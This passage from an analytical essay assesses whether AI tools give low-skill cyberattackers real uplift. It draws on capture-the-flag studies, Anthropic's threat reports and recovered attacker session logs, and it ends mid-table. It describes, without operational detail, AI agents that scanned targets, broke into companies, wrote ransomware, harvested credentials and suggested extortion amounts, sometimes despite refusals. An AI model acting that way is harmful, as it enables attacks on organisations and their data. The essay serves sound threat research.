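False leads probably did more harm here than they would to most attackers, because nobody could run the program to check them. On a real machine, a beginner who tries to exploit an invented flaw finds out fairly soon that it doesn't work. An agent that runs commands can test its own guesses before the user sees them. Part of an agent's advantage over a chatbot may therefore be that it explains things better, because it has had a chance to discard wrong explanations.

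Both the models and the participants limit how far these results apply to low-skill attackers today. The study ran in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The novices had an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering. They needed explanations of a particular program but already knew what sort of thing to look for, whereas a script kiddie probably would not know that.

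### Teams with agents at NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid, the Hack The Box contest that IT Brief New Zealand covered, ran for three days in November 2025 and had 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the human-only and AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge. The agents worked under human oversight, so the comparison tests delegation by people who could step in.

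The headline gains of 1.4 times for all teams and 4.1 times for elite teams are in speed, based on the median time teams took on the challenges they solved. The advantage in the number of challenges solved, by contrast, is largest when all teams are included.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only | Speed with AI, relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
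| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Press coverage of the contest also describes less-skilled teams' weaker results in terms of speed. Hack The Box's press release says that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI teams as marginally slower on average across all solving teams, although Hack The Box's own report has them 43% faster. Both could be true if the article uses a mean and the report a median, because a few teams that spent many hours in loops would raise the mean and barely affect the median.

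As in RAND's trial, people who finish only because of AI can make the AI group look slower. For an unskilled criminal, the solve rate usually matters more than speed.

If the comparison is fair, about half of the AI teams' solve-rate advantage comes from teams that would otherwise have solved nothing. Of the AI teams, 87 of 120 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.6. Among teams that solved at least one, the average solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.7. The published figure of 3.2 is higher because Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as a popular one.

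#### Who chose to bring an agent

The comparison is probably not fair, because teams chose whether to use agents. Connecting an agent to the contest took some technical ability and commitment, while a human-only team could sign up on a whim. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, so many of them may have been casual participants.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that serious teams solve 20% of the challenges and casual teams 2%, with or without AI. If 90% of the AI teams and 40% of the human-only teams are serious, the average solve rate will be 18.2% for the AI teams and 9.2% for the human-only teams. AI would appear to nearly double the solve rate despite having no effect. The apparent advantage would also shrink towards the top of the ranking, where all the teams are serious. Hack The Box interprets this same pattern as AI helping weaker teams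 most.

If the AI teams did solve challenges with their agents, self-selection can't fully explain their results, but it makes the size of the agents' effect impossible to estimate from these figures. A later contest suggests that stronger teams are more likely to adopt agents. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for business security teams, 54 teams had registered agent accounts, and 17 of them finished in the top 25. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this association does not prove that agents caused stronger performance. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points awarded, so many of the leading teams would probably have done well without them. People could also use AI from their ordinary accounts, which this figure would miss.

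If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the 4.1-fold gain in speed for elite teams is based on only six AI teams. It also does not mean that elite teams produced 4.1 times as much, despite the phrase "up to 4.1x more output" in the press release. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training to companies, and the report's subtitle for security managers is "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025". The report recommends training staff in both security fundamentals and how to direct AI agents. The company would benefit if customers believed that AI is powerful and that only trained people can use it well, which is what the elite speed figure suggests. This interest is a reason to give more weight to the report's counts than to the career advice built on them. It doesn't make the figures wrong, and the report includes results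 that don't fit this message well, such as the large solve-rate advantage among lower-ranked teams.

### What novices ask for

Contest participants, like attackers, mainly want the result, so their conversations with AI give some idea of the help attackers would seek. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a study of contest design, classified 48 such conversations and found that in 29 of them (60%), participants depended on the AI for answers, mainly requesting next steps or complete solutions. In another 11, participants gave some direction but still relied on the AI to carry out what followed. Blind iteration, in which people try again without working out what went wrong, appeared in 26 of the 48.

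This looks like a strong demand for execution, but the main category combines requests for the next step, where the person wants an explanation, with requests for the complete solution, where they want the AI to write a tool or do the work. Counting these separately would show much more clearly which kind of help novices seek.

The most detailed records come from a 24-hour student contest with 17 new challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,299 messages between 41 participants and an AI assistant. Many participants had said they intended to work cooperatively with the AI, but teams increasingly gave it whole tasks as the contest went on. Novices put too little technical detail in their prompts, and less expert users went "answer shopping", repeating a request in the hope of a better reply.

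What people ask for doesn't necessarily show what they lack. A participant with an hour left may request a complete solution because they don't know how to start, or because they know how but are in a hurry. Participants who weren't beginners also drifted towards delegation, so a lack of knowledge can't explain all of it.

Incentives also affect what people ask AI for. In the reverse engineering study, 625 of the 1,517 requests were for summaries of a function, and only 75 went through the open chat. But participants had buttons for requesting explanations and had to submit an explanation at the end. In a contest that rewards finding a hidden string, players ask for the string. Criminals also need a result rather than an explanation, so their requests would probably look more like those of the contest players.

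Some novices did use AI to learn. Tang and colleagues observed participants with little or no contest knowledge learning missing concepts from the assistant, then solving challenges they could not otherwise have approached. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an occasional player encountered an unfamiliar restriction on the code they were trying to run. The AI named the type of restriction and suggested a general approach without giving the answer, and the player carried on. Lack of knowledge was the bottleneck for that player at that point. In another challenge, an assistant confidently reconstructed the wrong route for a ship because it relied on general maritime knowledge instead of the data it had received. A beginner has little chance of noticing such an error.

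#### When the user is the bottleneck

Tang and colleagues conclude that human teams were often held back more by participants' poor instructions and missing context than by the models. They also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32 in model usage. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports a similar result in biology. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but AI models working alone often did better still.

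If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, not knowing what to ask hurts the person's results more than their effort helps. An agent avoids this problem by writing its own instructions.

The second-place result somewhat overstates how well agents perform, because Tang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent software and model with sharply varying scores, and a novice would not know in advance which one to choose. The agents also had different tools from the chat assistant and may have run on better models than some of the teams chose, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

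Skill with AI seemed to make up for some missing security skill. Participants with little contest expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate contest expertise and little AI expertise solved few challenges. However, the study measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, and the highest level required more than ten. Anyone who has solved that many has also had a good deal of practice at security. The study also had only 41 participants, so there were few people with each combination of skills.

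### Whether AI levels skill or multiplies it

AI levels skill if weak users gain more from it than strong users, and multiplies skill if strong users gain more. Che and colleagues found levelling, as did Basque and colleagues. On its face, RAND's trial also showed levelling, with Aguirre and colleagues measuring gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on the easiest chain. Hack The Box found levelling in solve rates but multiplication in speed among the same teams in one contest.

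That last result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Solve rates have a ceiling. A team that would have solved 34 of 36 challenges without AI can gain only two from it, while a team that would have solved three can gain up to 33. Speed has no such ceiling, so it can still improve among people who already solve nearly everything. Studies that count completed tasks will therefore tend to find levelling, while those that time skilled people will tend to find multiplication.

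Measuring AI's benefit as a ratio instead of a difference can also change which challenges it appears to help with most. At NeuroGrid, AI teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1%. For the "easy" challenges, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. From "very easy" to "easy", the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.4, but the gap falls from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2. Hack The Box uses the ratio, which peaks on medium challenges, to argue that mid-career analysts gain most. It also confuses the difficulty of a challenge with the skill of the person attempting it, since both beginners and experts could try the medium ones.

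Studies also differ in whether they rank people by their results without AI or with it. Ranking by results without AI biases a study towards finding that AI narrows the skill gap, because of the regression to the mean described above. Ranking by results with AI has the opposite bias. NeuroGrid ranked its AI teams this way, so the lower-performing ones include capable people whose agents got stuck, and the elite ones include people of ordinary skill whose agents happened to work well. Its finding that AI speeds up elite teams most is therefore weak evidence on whether people who were already skilled gain most.

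Basque and colleagues avoided both biases by asking people about their expertise in advance, and RAND likewise based its tiers on people's backgrounds. In both studies, the less skilled gained more. This is the best evidence for levelling, but RAND's gains were not statistically significant. In the reverse engineering study, the gain was significant for novices and not for experts, which does not by itself prove that the two gains differ. With 24 people in each group, the experts could have gained a fair amount without the study detecting it.

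Whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts probably also depends on the kind of help it gives. It narrows the gap when its output is useful to someone who cannot judge it. For example, a novice can use the name of a standard algorithm as well as an expert can, and the expert would have recognised the algorithm anyway. AI widens the gap when the user has to choose the direction, notice mistakes or rescue a stalled run, because experts do these things better. If a chatbot suggests five possible flaws and only one is real, the list is more useful to someone who can tell which one it is.

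If this is right, the answer should change as models improve, because an agent that can recover by itself when it gets stuck doesn't need a skilled supervisor. Data from picoCTF, a student contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, fit this. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of results. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only their completion times separated them.

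Kearns and colleagues infer AI's role from the timing and size of the change, without having observed who used it. The newcomers of 2026 may also have been better prepared in other ways, and the challenges differ from year to year. But the median time to the first solution of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026, and better teaching would be hard-pressed to explain that drop. The tie at the top is partly a ceiling effect, and harder challenges might have separated those teams again.

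In the same data, 84% of people who returned to the contest before AI tools were widespread improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues point out that percentiles are relative, so a person who improves can still fall behind if everyone else improves faster. If newcomers can now get from an agent what used to take a year of practice, that practice no longer gives returning contestants much of a lead. The ranking doesn't measure whether newcomers understand what they submitted.

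For low-skill attackers, whether they can now finish an attack matters more than how far they trail skilled attackers. AI could widen that gap and still let many more beginners succeed, or narrow it while nearly all of them still fail at the same late step.

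## A ransomware seller who depended on a model

Evidence about what criminals get from AI comes largely from the companies whose models they use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person in the UK who sold ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Anthropic, which tracks the seller as GTG-5004, concluded that this person apparently could not build the core of the product, or fix it when it failed, without Claude.

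The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and offered three products. The ransomware program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed they were all "for educational and research use only". Buyers would carry out any attacks themselves, so the case is about making tools rather than breaking into systems.

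### What Claude supplied

In Anthropic's account, Claude helped mostly by writing the tools. It wrote code to encrypt victims' files, stop victims from restoring them, and hide the program from security software. The seller contributed what Anthropic calls "continued directional prompting". Over successive requests, the product grew from basic encryption into a package with its own delivery methods and control system.

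Anthropic mentions debugging only when it says that the seller seemed unable to troubleshoot without Claude. This implies that the seller brought failures back to the model, but Anthropic doesn't describe any specific fix. If the seller was as unskilled as Anthropic believes, these fixes may have mattered as much as the first drafts, because long programs rarely work the first time and the seller wouldn't have understood the code well enough to repair it.

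The account includes almost no examples of Claude explaining things to the seller, although it may well have done so. The seller could have learned which features the product needed from Claude, or from competitors' adverts, which any forum member can read. If Claude proposed the features, it helped plan the product through explanation as well as writing the tools. Either way, Anthropic thinks the seller did not understand how the more advanced features worked, so the seller apparently did not need to understand them to sell them.

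The seller was not a complete beginner. The report labels the case "no-code malware", but in a shorter summary Anthropic (2025) says the seller had "only basic coding skills". Basic skills are enough to run a program, notice that it has failed and paste the error into a chat. One forum member in Hughes and colleagues' study thought a person needed at least roughly that much skill to get useful code from a model.

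### An extortionist and a workforce

In two other cases in the report, users needed the model again for each new task. In the first, a criminal used the coding agent Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways in, collected login details, moved through networks and took data. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to suggest how much to ask for.

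The operator delegated this work, including the debugging. When the first attempts to get past security software failed, Claude came up with others. But the operator was probably not a low-skill attacker. Anthropic calls them sophisticated, and the agent worked from a standing file of instructions that set out the operator's preferred methods. The file is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a beginner could have copied much of it. *Junk gun ransomware*, a study of low-tier criminal forums by the security company Sophos, found members sharing manuals from well-known ransomware groups.

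If the operator already knew the trade, most of the gain was throughput uplift, with one person attacking more organisations than they could have handled by hand. It would matter little to such a person that the agent taught them nothing, but a beginner depends on which decisions the agent leaves to its user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases it describes as notable and novel rather than typical, found that operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking and left the specifics to the AI. They still chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed the results. Members of the forums that Sophos studied asked each other for advice on these matters, such as how to pick a victim and how much to demand. An agent that handles only the technical work would leave those beginners stuck, although the extortion case suggests that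 they could ask the model about ransom amounts too.

In the other case, which involved no break-ins, North Korean operatives used false identities to get remote programming jobs at technology companies, and their pay went to the regime. They used Claude both to win the jobs and to do the work. Anthropic classified 61% of their use as front-end development (the parts of a website that visitors see), 26% as general programming, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as work on servers. About 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job.

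These workers seem to have needed explanation, debugging and tool-writing together. Anthropic's sample prompts include requests to explain a line of code, revise a program and say what a smiley face means. Its staff wrote these samples as illustrations, so they don't show how often real workers asked such things. The percentages don't help much either, because they describe subjects and not kinds of help, so a competent front-end developer who used Claude all day might produce much the same breakdown.

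The workers could have provided the best evidence on whether people learn from this kind of help, because their work was similar from day to day. If they were learning, they should have asked fewer basic questions the longer they held a job. Anthropic published no figures over time, so its claim that they could not write basic code by themselves may describe people in their first month or people who had learned nothing in a year.

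If all three depended on Claude as much as Anthropic suggests, a ban would hurt the North Korean worker soonest and the ransomware seller last, provided they could not open another account or switch to another company's model. The worker would need help with a new task the next morning. The extortionist would keep the stolen data and passwords but would have to break into the next organisation by hand. The seller would still have a finished program and could go on selling it until security companies learned to recognise it, but could not easily repair or extend it.

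### Testing the claim of dependence

Anthropic could see that the seller used Claude, which outsiders usually have to infer. The security company Volexity, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, warned that no single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model. But Anthropic could not see what the seller would have managed without Claude. The seller relied on Claude if it did most of the work, but depended on it only if they could not have done the work otherwise.

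In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking developer knew well how Windows works internally, yet still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. A capable person who wants to save time may ask for the same code as someone who could never have written it, so it is easy to confuse the two.

Asking a model to write all the difficult parts of malware is weak evidence that a person lacks skill. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the malware makers who use a model couldn't work without it. If 90% of these unskilled makers and 60% of the skilled ones make that request, it raises the probability that a person is unskilled only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that 70% of the unskilled makers, but only 5% of the skilled ones, fail to notice an obvious error in the code. Missing the error would raise the probability from 50% to 93%. Evidence of what a person fails to understand is therefore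 more useful, but a list of what the model wrote doesn't provide it.

| Evidence | What would support dependence | What Anthropic disclosed about the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | Failed or crude programs from before the seller used Claude | A first sales post from 17 January 2025 |
| Transcripts | Elementary questions, or errors the seller did not notice | Rough phases of development, but no prompts |
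| A period without AI | No repairs or new features | That it had banned the account |
| Whether the product worked | Independent tests, victims or satisfied buyers | Its own technical analysis, the seller's adverts and a statement that criminals bought the packages |

The date of the first sales post would be more useful if Anthropic had also given the date when the seller first asked Claude for ransomware code. If the post came first, the seller either had a product from somewhere else or was advertising one that did not exist yet.

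The ban could have been a rough test of whether the seller depended on AI. If the seller had kept releasing improved versions without any AI, the claim of dependence would be wrong. If the releases had stopped, the claim would be more plausible, but the seller might also have stopped for fear of the police. A switch to another model would show that the seller wanted AI help, but not that they needed it.

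Anthropic's wording also became firmer when it summarised the case. In the full report, it mostly writes that the seller "appears" unable to build or troubleshoot the difficult parts. The summary is equally cautious for one sentence, but then states that without Claude the seller "could not implement or troubleshoot core malware components". A commenter on Schneier's blog post about the report, *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), called this "a very bold claim" and suggested that AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are. The suspicion is fair, but Anthropic was also making the unflattering admission that its safeguards had failed to stop someone from making ransomware.

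The same reader pointed out that the account doesn't make clear whether the malware worked. Anthropic judged it capable and reported that the seller had sold it to other criminals, but gave no sales figures and identified no victims. In ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools*, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, says that even relatively low-skilled people can now launch sophisticated attacks. The seller's case doesn't establish that, because it shows only that someone was selling a product Anthropic considered capable.

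Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* argues that ransomware straight from a chatbot has not been tested in real attacks, which is how programmers learn what works. This is a good objection to a first version, but it is weaker when the seller has customers, because they will complain when the program fails and the seller can pass their complaints on to the model.

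A later study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, offers some indirect evidence. Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on computers that Palo Alto's software protects. All 12 triggered an alert, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Most of the other samples were demonstrations by researchers or tests that companies ran on their own defences, so 12 in 405 is not a success rate. Buyers of cheap ransomware also tend to look for victims without such protection. Sophos reports that one forum member told others they were targeting "5-6 companies with no IT security at all". Still, the study makes it doubtful that AI-written ransomware would get past good security software, even if its seller promises that it will.

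Anthropic's account is therefore good evidence that Claude wrote most of the difficult code, and moderate evidence that this seller could not have written it. Whether the seller could have obtained ransomware another way is a separate question.

### Ransomware was already for sale

Without AI, people could still have bought ransomware, and cheap versions were easy to find. Sophos found 19 independently made types on four forums between June 2023 and February 2024. Their median price was $375, slightly less than the $400 GTG-5004 charged for its program. Two of the 19 were open-source, and the maker of a third gave it away after struggling to sell it. Kits for making copies of better-known ransomware were also available.

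One more seller therefore changed little for buyers, though they may have got a better program for their money. Only three of the 19 adverts mentioned deleting the backup copies that Windows keeps, and only two mentioned features that hinder analysis, whereas GTG-5004's product had both. If the features worked, this would be a real gain for buyers, but a small one compared with getting ransomware in the first place.

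The objection also applies to the seller. They depended on Claude to write ransomware, but they could have sold ransomware without it by buying someone else's source code and renaming it. One developer on the forums was asking $800 for their source code.

A defender of Anthropic's view can reply that AI changes who can make and sell ransomware, not only who can buy it. Below the buyers and sellers, Sophos found would-be makers who were asking which programming language to use, or had started a project and were "confused about what to do next". A model that writes and repairs code could get many of them to a finished product. It would also let them alter the product and deal with customers' complaints, which someone reselling code they can't read will struggle to do. The reply is right about the seller, GTG-5004, who apparently became a developer of sorts by using Claude and would have been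 a reseller if they had bought the source code instead.

This may matter little to victims, because on these forums a shortage of sellers probably wasn't holding attacks back. There was enough supply that one maker had to give the product away. People who already had ransomware, or could easily get it, had other problems. One had broken into a network but had never deployed ransomware and asked for a tutorial. Another couldn't work out how to configure the program. Others had written their own and didn't know what to charge for it.

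A chatbot might have solved these problems, but another $400 kit would not have solved any of them. Some people needed an explanation and others needed debugging. Several were near the end of the attack chain, where, under the simplest version of the knowledge view, ignorance should not be the obstacle. People who ask for advice on forums are those who feel they need it, so their posts cannot show how common the problem was.

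The case also shows a gap in the evidence from forums, where Hughes and colleagues looked for a market in adapted tools and found none. GTG-5004 was selling a tool made with AI, but a seller has little reason to tell customers that a chatbot wrote the product. Someone searching the forums for discussion of AI could read the advert without realising that AI was involved.

A better test would be to count first-time sellers and check how many had asked beginners' questions a few months earlier. If AI is turning beginners into makers, more new sellers should have done so than before. The 19 types that Sophos found over nine months are a starting point for this comparison, although ChatGPT was already available and some of their makers may have used it.

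## Attackers whose AI session records were recovered

Anthropic published none of the ransomware seller's conversations with Claude, so outsiders cannot check how much the seller understood. Investigators do have the conversations of a few other attackers, or something close to them, because the attackers left them on servers that other people could read. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep logs on the machine where they run. A full log contains each prompt the user typed, the commands the agent ran and their output.

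Session logs are the most direct evidence of what an AI did for an attacker because they record the steps in order. An investigator can see a step fail and then see whether the user worked out the fault, pasted the error into the chat or just told the agent to carry on. This is hard to tell from the finished malware, which looks much the same whether its maker or a model repaired it.

Even a complete log leaves out what the user knew without asking and anything they did in another program. It also can't show what they would have achieved without AI. Investigators often recover much less than a complete log.

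### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's security researchers worked mostly from files. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker looked for firewalls whose control page was open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The researchers saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

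The attacker had stored attack plans, victims' settings and source code on a server that anyone could open. AWS used these files to rate the attacker's own skill as low to medium, enough to run standard attack tools and automate routine tasks. The attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services for much of the rest, including plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates, and a large collection of scripts. One script was a tool for mapping a victim's network from inside. The researchers recognised AI's work in the tool partly by its style, such as comments that only repeated the name of the function below them. The tool worked for the attacker's purposes but failed in unusual conditions.

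Inside several organisations, the attacker took complete databases of login details and went after backup servers, a step that often comes before ransomware. But attempts beyond the easiest routes mostly failed. The attacker's notes record services that were already patched, ports that were closed and flaws that did not apply to the system. The notes on one victim describe the important machines as "well-protected". The attacker gave up on such targets and moved to easier ones.

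According to AWS, the plans contained accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and could not debug a failed attempt. If so, this attacker had plenty of explanation and ready-made tools but could not fix a step that failed, which is roughly what the execution view predicts.

The failures in the notes only partly fit this reading, because debugging cannot open a closed port or restore a flaw the victim has patched. A better attacker would have looked for another way in, which takes knowledge as well as the ability to run commands. This attacker asked a model for such knowledge at least once, giving it a map of a victim's internal network and working logins and requesting a plan for reaching more systems. Whether the plan worked isn't in the published account.

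The clearest gain was in throughput. The attacker got into more than 600 devices in 39 days, or about 15 a day, and AWS believes that this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. AWS did not measure this, and its view may overstate AI's contribution, because attackers were guessing passwords in bulk long before chatbots existed, and the scanners used here were free. AI mainly wrote the code that joined the scanners together and sorted the results. Several of the devices could also belong to one organisation, and the device count gives little indication of how many networks the attacker got any further into.

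### A young man with a stolen copy of Claude

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on a much fuller record. An attacker had broken into a server owned by a friend of OALABS's malware researchers and was using it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working folder. It contained files on the breach of at least 14 companies and more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, including the prompts and the models' internal reasoning. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the best models available when OALABS published the report in June 2026.

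The researchers believe the attacker was a young man in Addis Ababa. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) and HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* summarise how he and the models divided the work.

| Stage | What he contributed | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Lists of addresses, and searches of an index of internet-connected devices | Found out which services on those machines were reachable |
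| Finding a way in | Instructions such as "recon this" | Looked up publicly documented flaws that might apply |
| Breaking in | General permission to go ahead | Wrote attack code, ran it and checked that it had worked |
| Taking data | Requests to continue | Collected passwords and copied databases |
| Making money | Questions about the value of the data and the trade in stolen access | Ranked the victims and suggested extortion, fraud or selling the access |

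He knew some hacking vocabulary, knew how to find possible targets and kept several stolen copies of Claude in archives for reuse. But in one prompt, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, he asked Claude whether an attacker had any chance of "getting a shell", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine. He knew what a break-in was supposed to achieve, but apparently couldn't tell from Claude's findings whether this one was possible.

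Press accounts also treat his failure to hide his identity as a sign that he was a beginner. He had Claude edit a CV with his full name and location. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the researchers first suspected he had planted the CV to mislead them. His technical prompts are better evidence of how little he could do himself, because covering one's tracks is a different skill from breaking in.

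Claude supplied both the knowledge and the execution in this case, so the logs can't show which the attacker needed more. They do show that he could get into companies without first learning how. His clearest requests for explanation were about the criminal business, which he had Codex research. If he had asked how each attack worked and then tried it himself, his successes and failures would be better evidence of whether explanation was enough.

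He had much less success making money. The researchers found no evidence that he profited from any of the breaches, although the logs would not necessarily record a sale he arranged elsewhere. The companies whose data he copied were harmed either way. One machine held a wallet with almost 70 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted. He had Claude plan a way to guess the password using 14 machines he had already broken into, and nothing published indicates that it worked. The models raised most of their objections when he was trying to make money, but he eventually got a list of suggestions, and there were only ten policy blocks in all the sessions.

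The young man may have got further than the FortiGate attacker, who had detailed plans and got stuck, because Claude could run commands and react to the results. Neither report has the figures to test this. Nobody has published how many companies the young man tried, and 14 breaches in 20 attempts would be a much higher success rate than 14 in 5,000. He too may have moved on from every well-defended target. AWS also doesn't say whether the FortiGate attacker ran every command by hand.

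Investigators have to separate the young man's sessions from another user's before they can count anything in his logs. He took his copy of Claude from a software developer's server in February 2026, and it came with months of the developer's sessions on website design. OALABS put the sessions in chronological order to tell the two users apart. An investigator who missed the change of user might have credited the attacker with the developer's programming skills.

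### Cisco's collection of prompt logs

Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, gathered AI session records from many attackers and published its findings in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the records came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and that the hackers had accidentally exposed them online. The researchers call the collection significant but don't give its size. They describe about ten cases, chosen to show the range of what they found, so the study can't show how common any pattern is.

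They sort the activity into three categories. In the first, people used AI as a software engineer to build malicious tools. In the second, they used it to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale. In the third, they used it to search for vulnerabilities, often for the "bug bounties" that companies pay to people who report flaws. Some of these people were probably doing nothing wrong. One worked within the written limits of a real bounty programme and catalogued more than 40 findings.

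Across all three categories, Cisco Talos concluded that users' existing skill largely determined what they got from AI. Unskilled users could build programs that technically worked but could do little to improve or update them. Skilled users built effective attack platforms.

The best example of an unskilled attacker is a person who wanted a tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic. They seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions already, but showed little understanding of programming. A model wrote the basic tool. The person then complained that the devices weren't connecting properly and that the program was too large, and went through repeated revisions. As the real purpose became clearer, the model increasingly refused to help. A more skilled person could have fixed the tool without the model, but this one needed its help with every fault. A model can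 therefore hold back an unskilled user by refusing to debug code, even after it has written that code.

The operator of a bulk-mail platform had the opposite mix of skills. Cisco Talos rates this person as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but a novice-to-intermediate developer. The operator left nearly all the engineering to AI, with instructions as short as "u do it", and a substantial share of the recorded work went into fixing problems that the AI's earlier changes had caused. The operator knew enough about email to distrust a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived. A newcomer might have believed it and never asked for a fix. This knowledge made the AI's debugging help more useful, though one email authentication fault lasted throughout the recorded period.

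In 64 sessions, a Portuguese-speaking security tester used an AI model both to explain things and to carry out tasks. It is unclear whether the tester had permission for all the work. The model issued more than 500 commands, chose tools and fixed failures, while the tester repeatedly asked how to run the code it had produced and what basic web terms meant. In one attack on a website's login, the model's program tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding the right one. If the password wasn't on the program's list, better explanations or a more capable agent wouldn't have helped.

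In another case, a Turkish-speaking operator used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once, and received payments from the mining. The operator used AI throughout their servers to repair services and change code, but the recovered conversations don't connect it to making or deploying the mining tools. Without those conversations, an investigator could easily have assumed that AI had built the tools.

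The link Cisco Talos draws between skill and results is believable but probably weaker than it looks. The researchers judged people's skill largely from the same records that contained their results, so they could have mistaken luck with the model for skill. NeuroGrid's team rankings have the same problem. Rating each person's skill from their opening prompts, before looking at how the project turned out, would reduce it.

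The young man in Addis Ababa also doesn't easily fit a simple rule that unskilled users get poor results, since he broke into at least 14 companies. Perhaps an agent enables many more people to break in, but what they can do with that access still depends on their own abilities. A few cases can suggest this but not establish it.

### An expert whose agent failed

Unit 42 investigated an operator in Zhuhai, China, who ran an agent based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The operator was not a low-skill attacker. They described themselves as a binary security researcher (someone who studies flaws in compiled programs) and maintained an automated service that collected news of serious vulnerabilities. They also carried out successful attacks without the agent, which supports that description.

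The operator controlled the agent through Telegram. In a session from 7 May 2026, investigators found no input from the operator beyond the initial task. The agent first picked a product for which it could find 84 installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but that installation's settings made the attack fail. The agent then compared other products and chose one with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40, and found three with vulnerable versions. All three required a login, which the downloaded attack code couldn't get past, and the recovered session ends without a successful attack.

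In separate campaigns that Unit 42 calls manual, the same operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Their success is weak evidence that human skill works better than delegating to AI, because these campaigns used different flaws against different targets and may also have involved AI. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders where they developed attack code and had limited the storage of its replies. The investigators recovered no Codex conversations and couldn't verify how the operator used it in the attacks that worked.

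The agent's failures help distinguish debugging an attack from succeeding at it. The agent correctly worked out why its attacks could not succeed, which is help the FortiGate attacker seems to have lacked, but it still did not get into the targets. Unit 42 says the agent failed by a narrow margin, because weaker settings would have let it in. That may be true, but a beginner with the same agent would also have failed that day, and would have had no skills of their own to fall back on.

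Another fairly capable operator used AI in a more limited way. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an exposed server that someone had used for more than 900 successful attacks to collect passwords and access keys. A member of The DFIR Report, the team that investigated, said the operator used Claude to understand and troubleshoot their own code and carried out the attacks with a separate tool. The investigators thought the operator was neither unsophisticated nor top-tier. People who ask AI to explain code aren't necessarily beginners, since a developer may need help with a large program they partly wrote.

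### How much of each kind

None of these investigators published a count of requests by kind of help, so the shares below are rough judgements based on their descriptions. Delegation in the table includes cases where an agent wrote a tool or fixed an error and then carried on by itself.

| Operator and skill | Explanation | Debugging | Tool-writing | Delegation |
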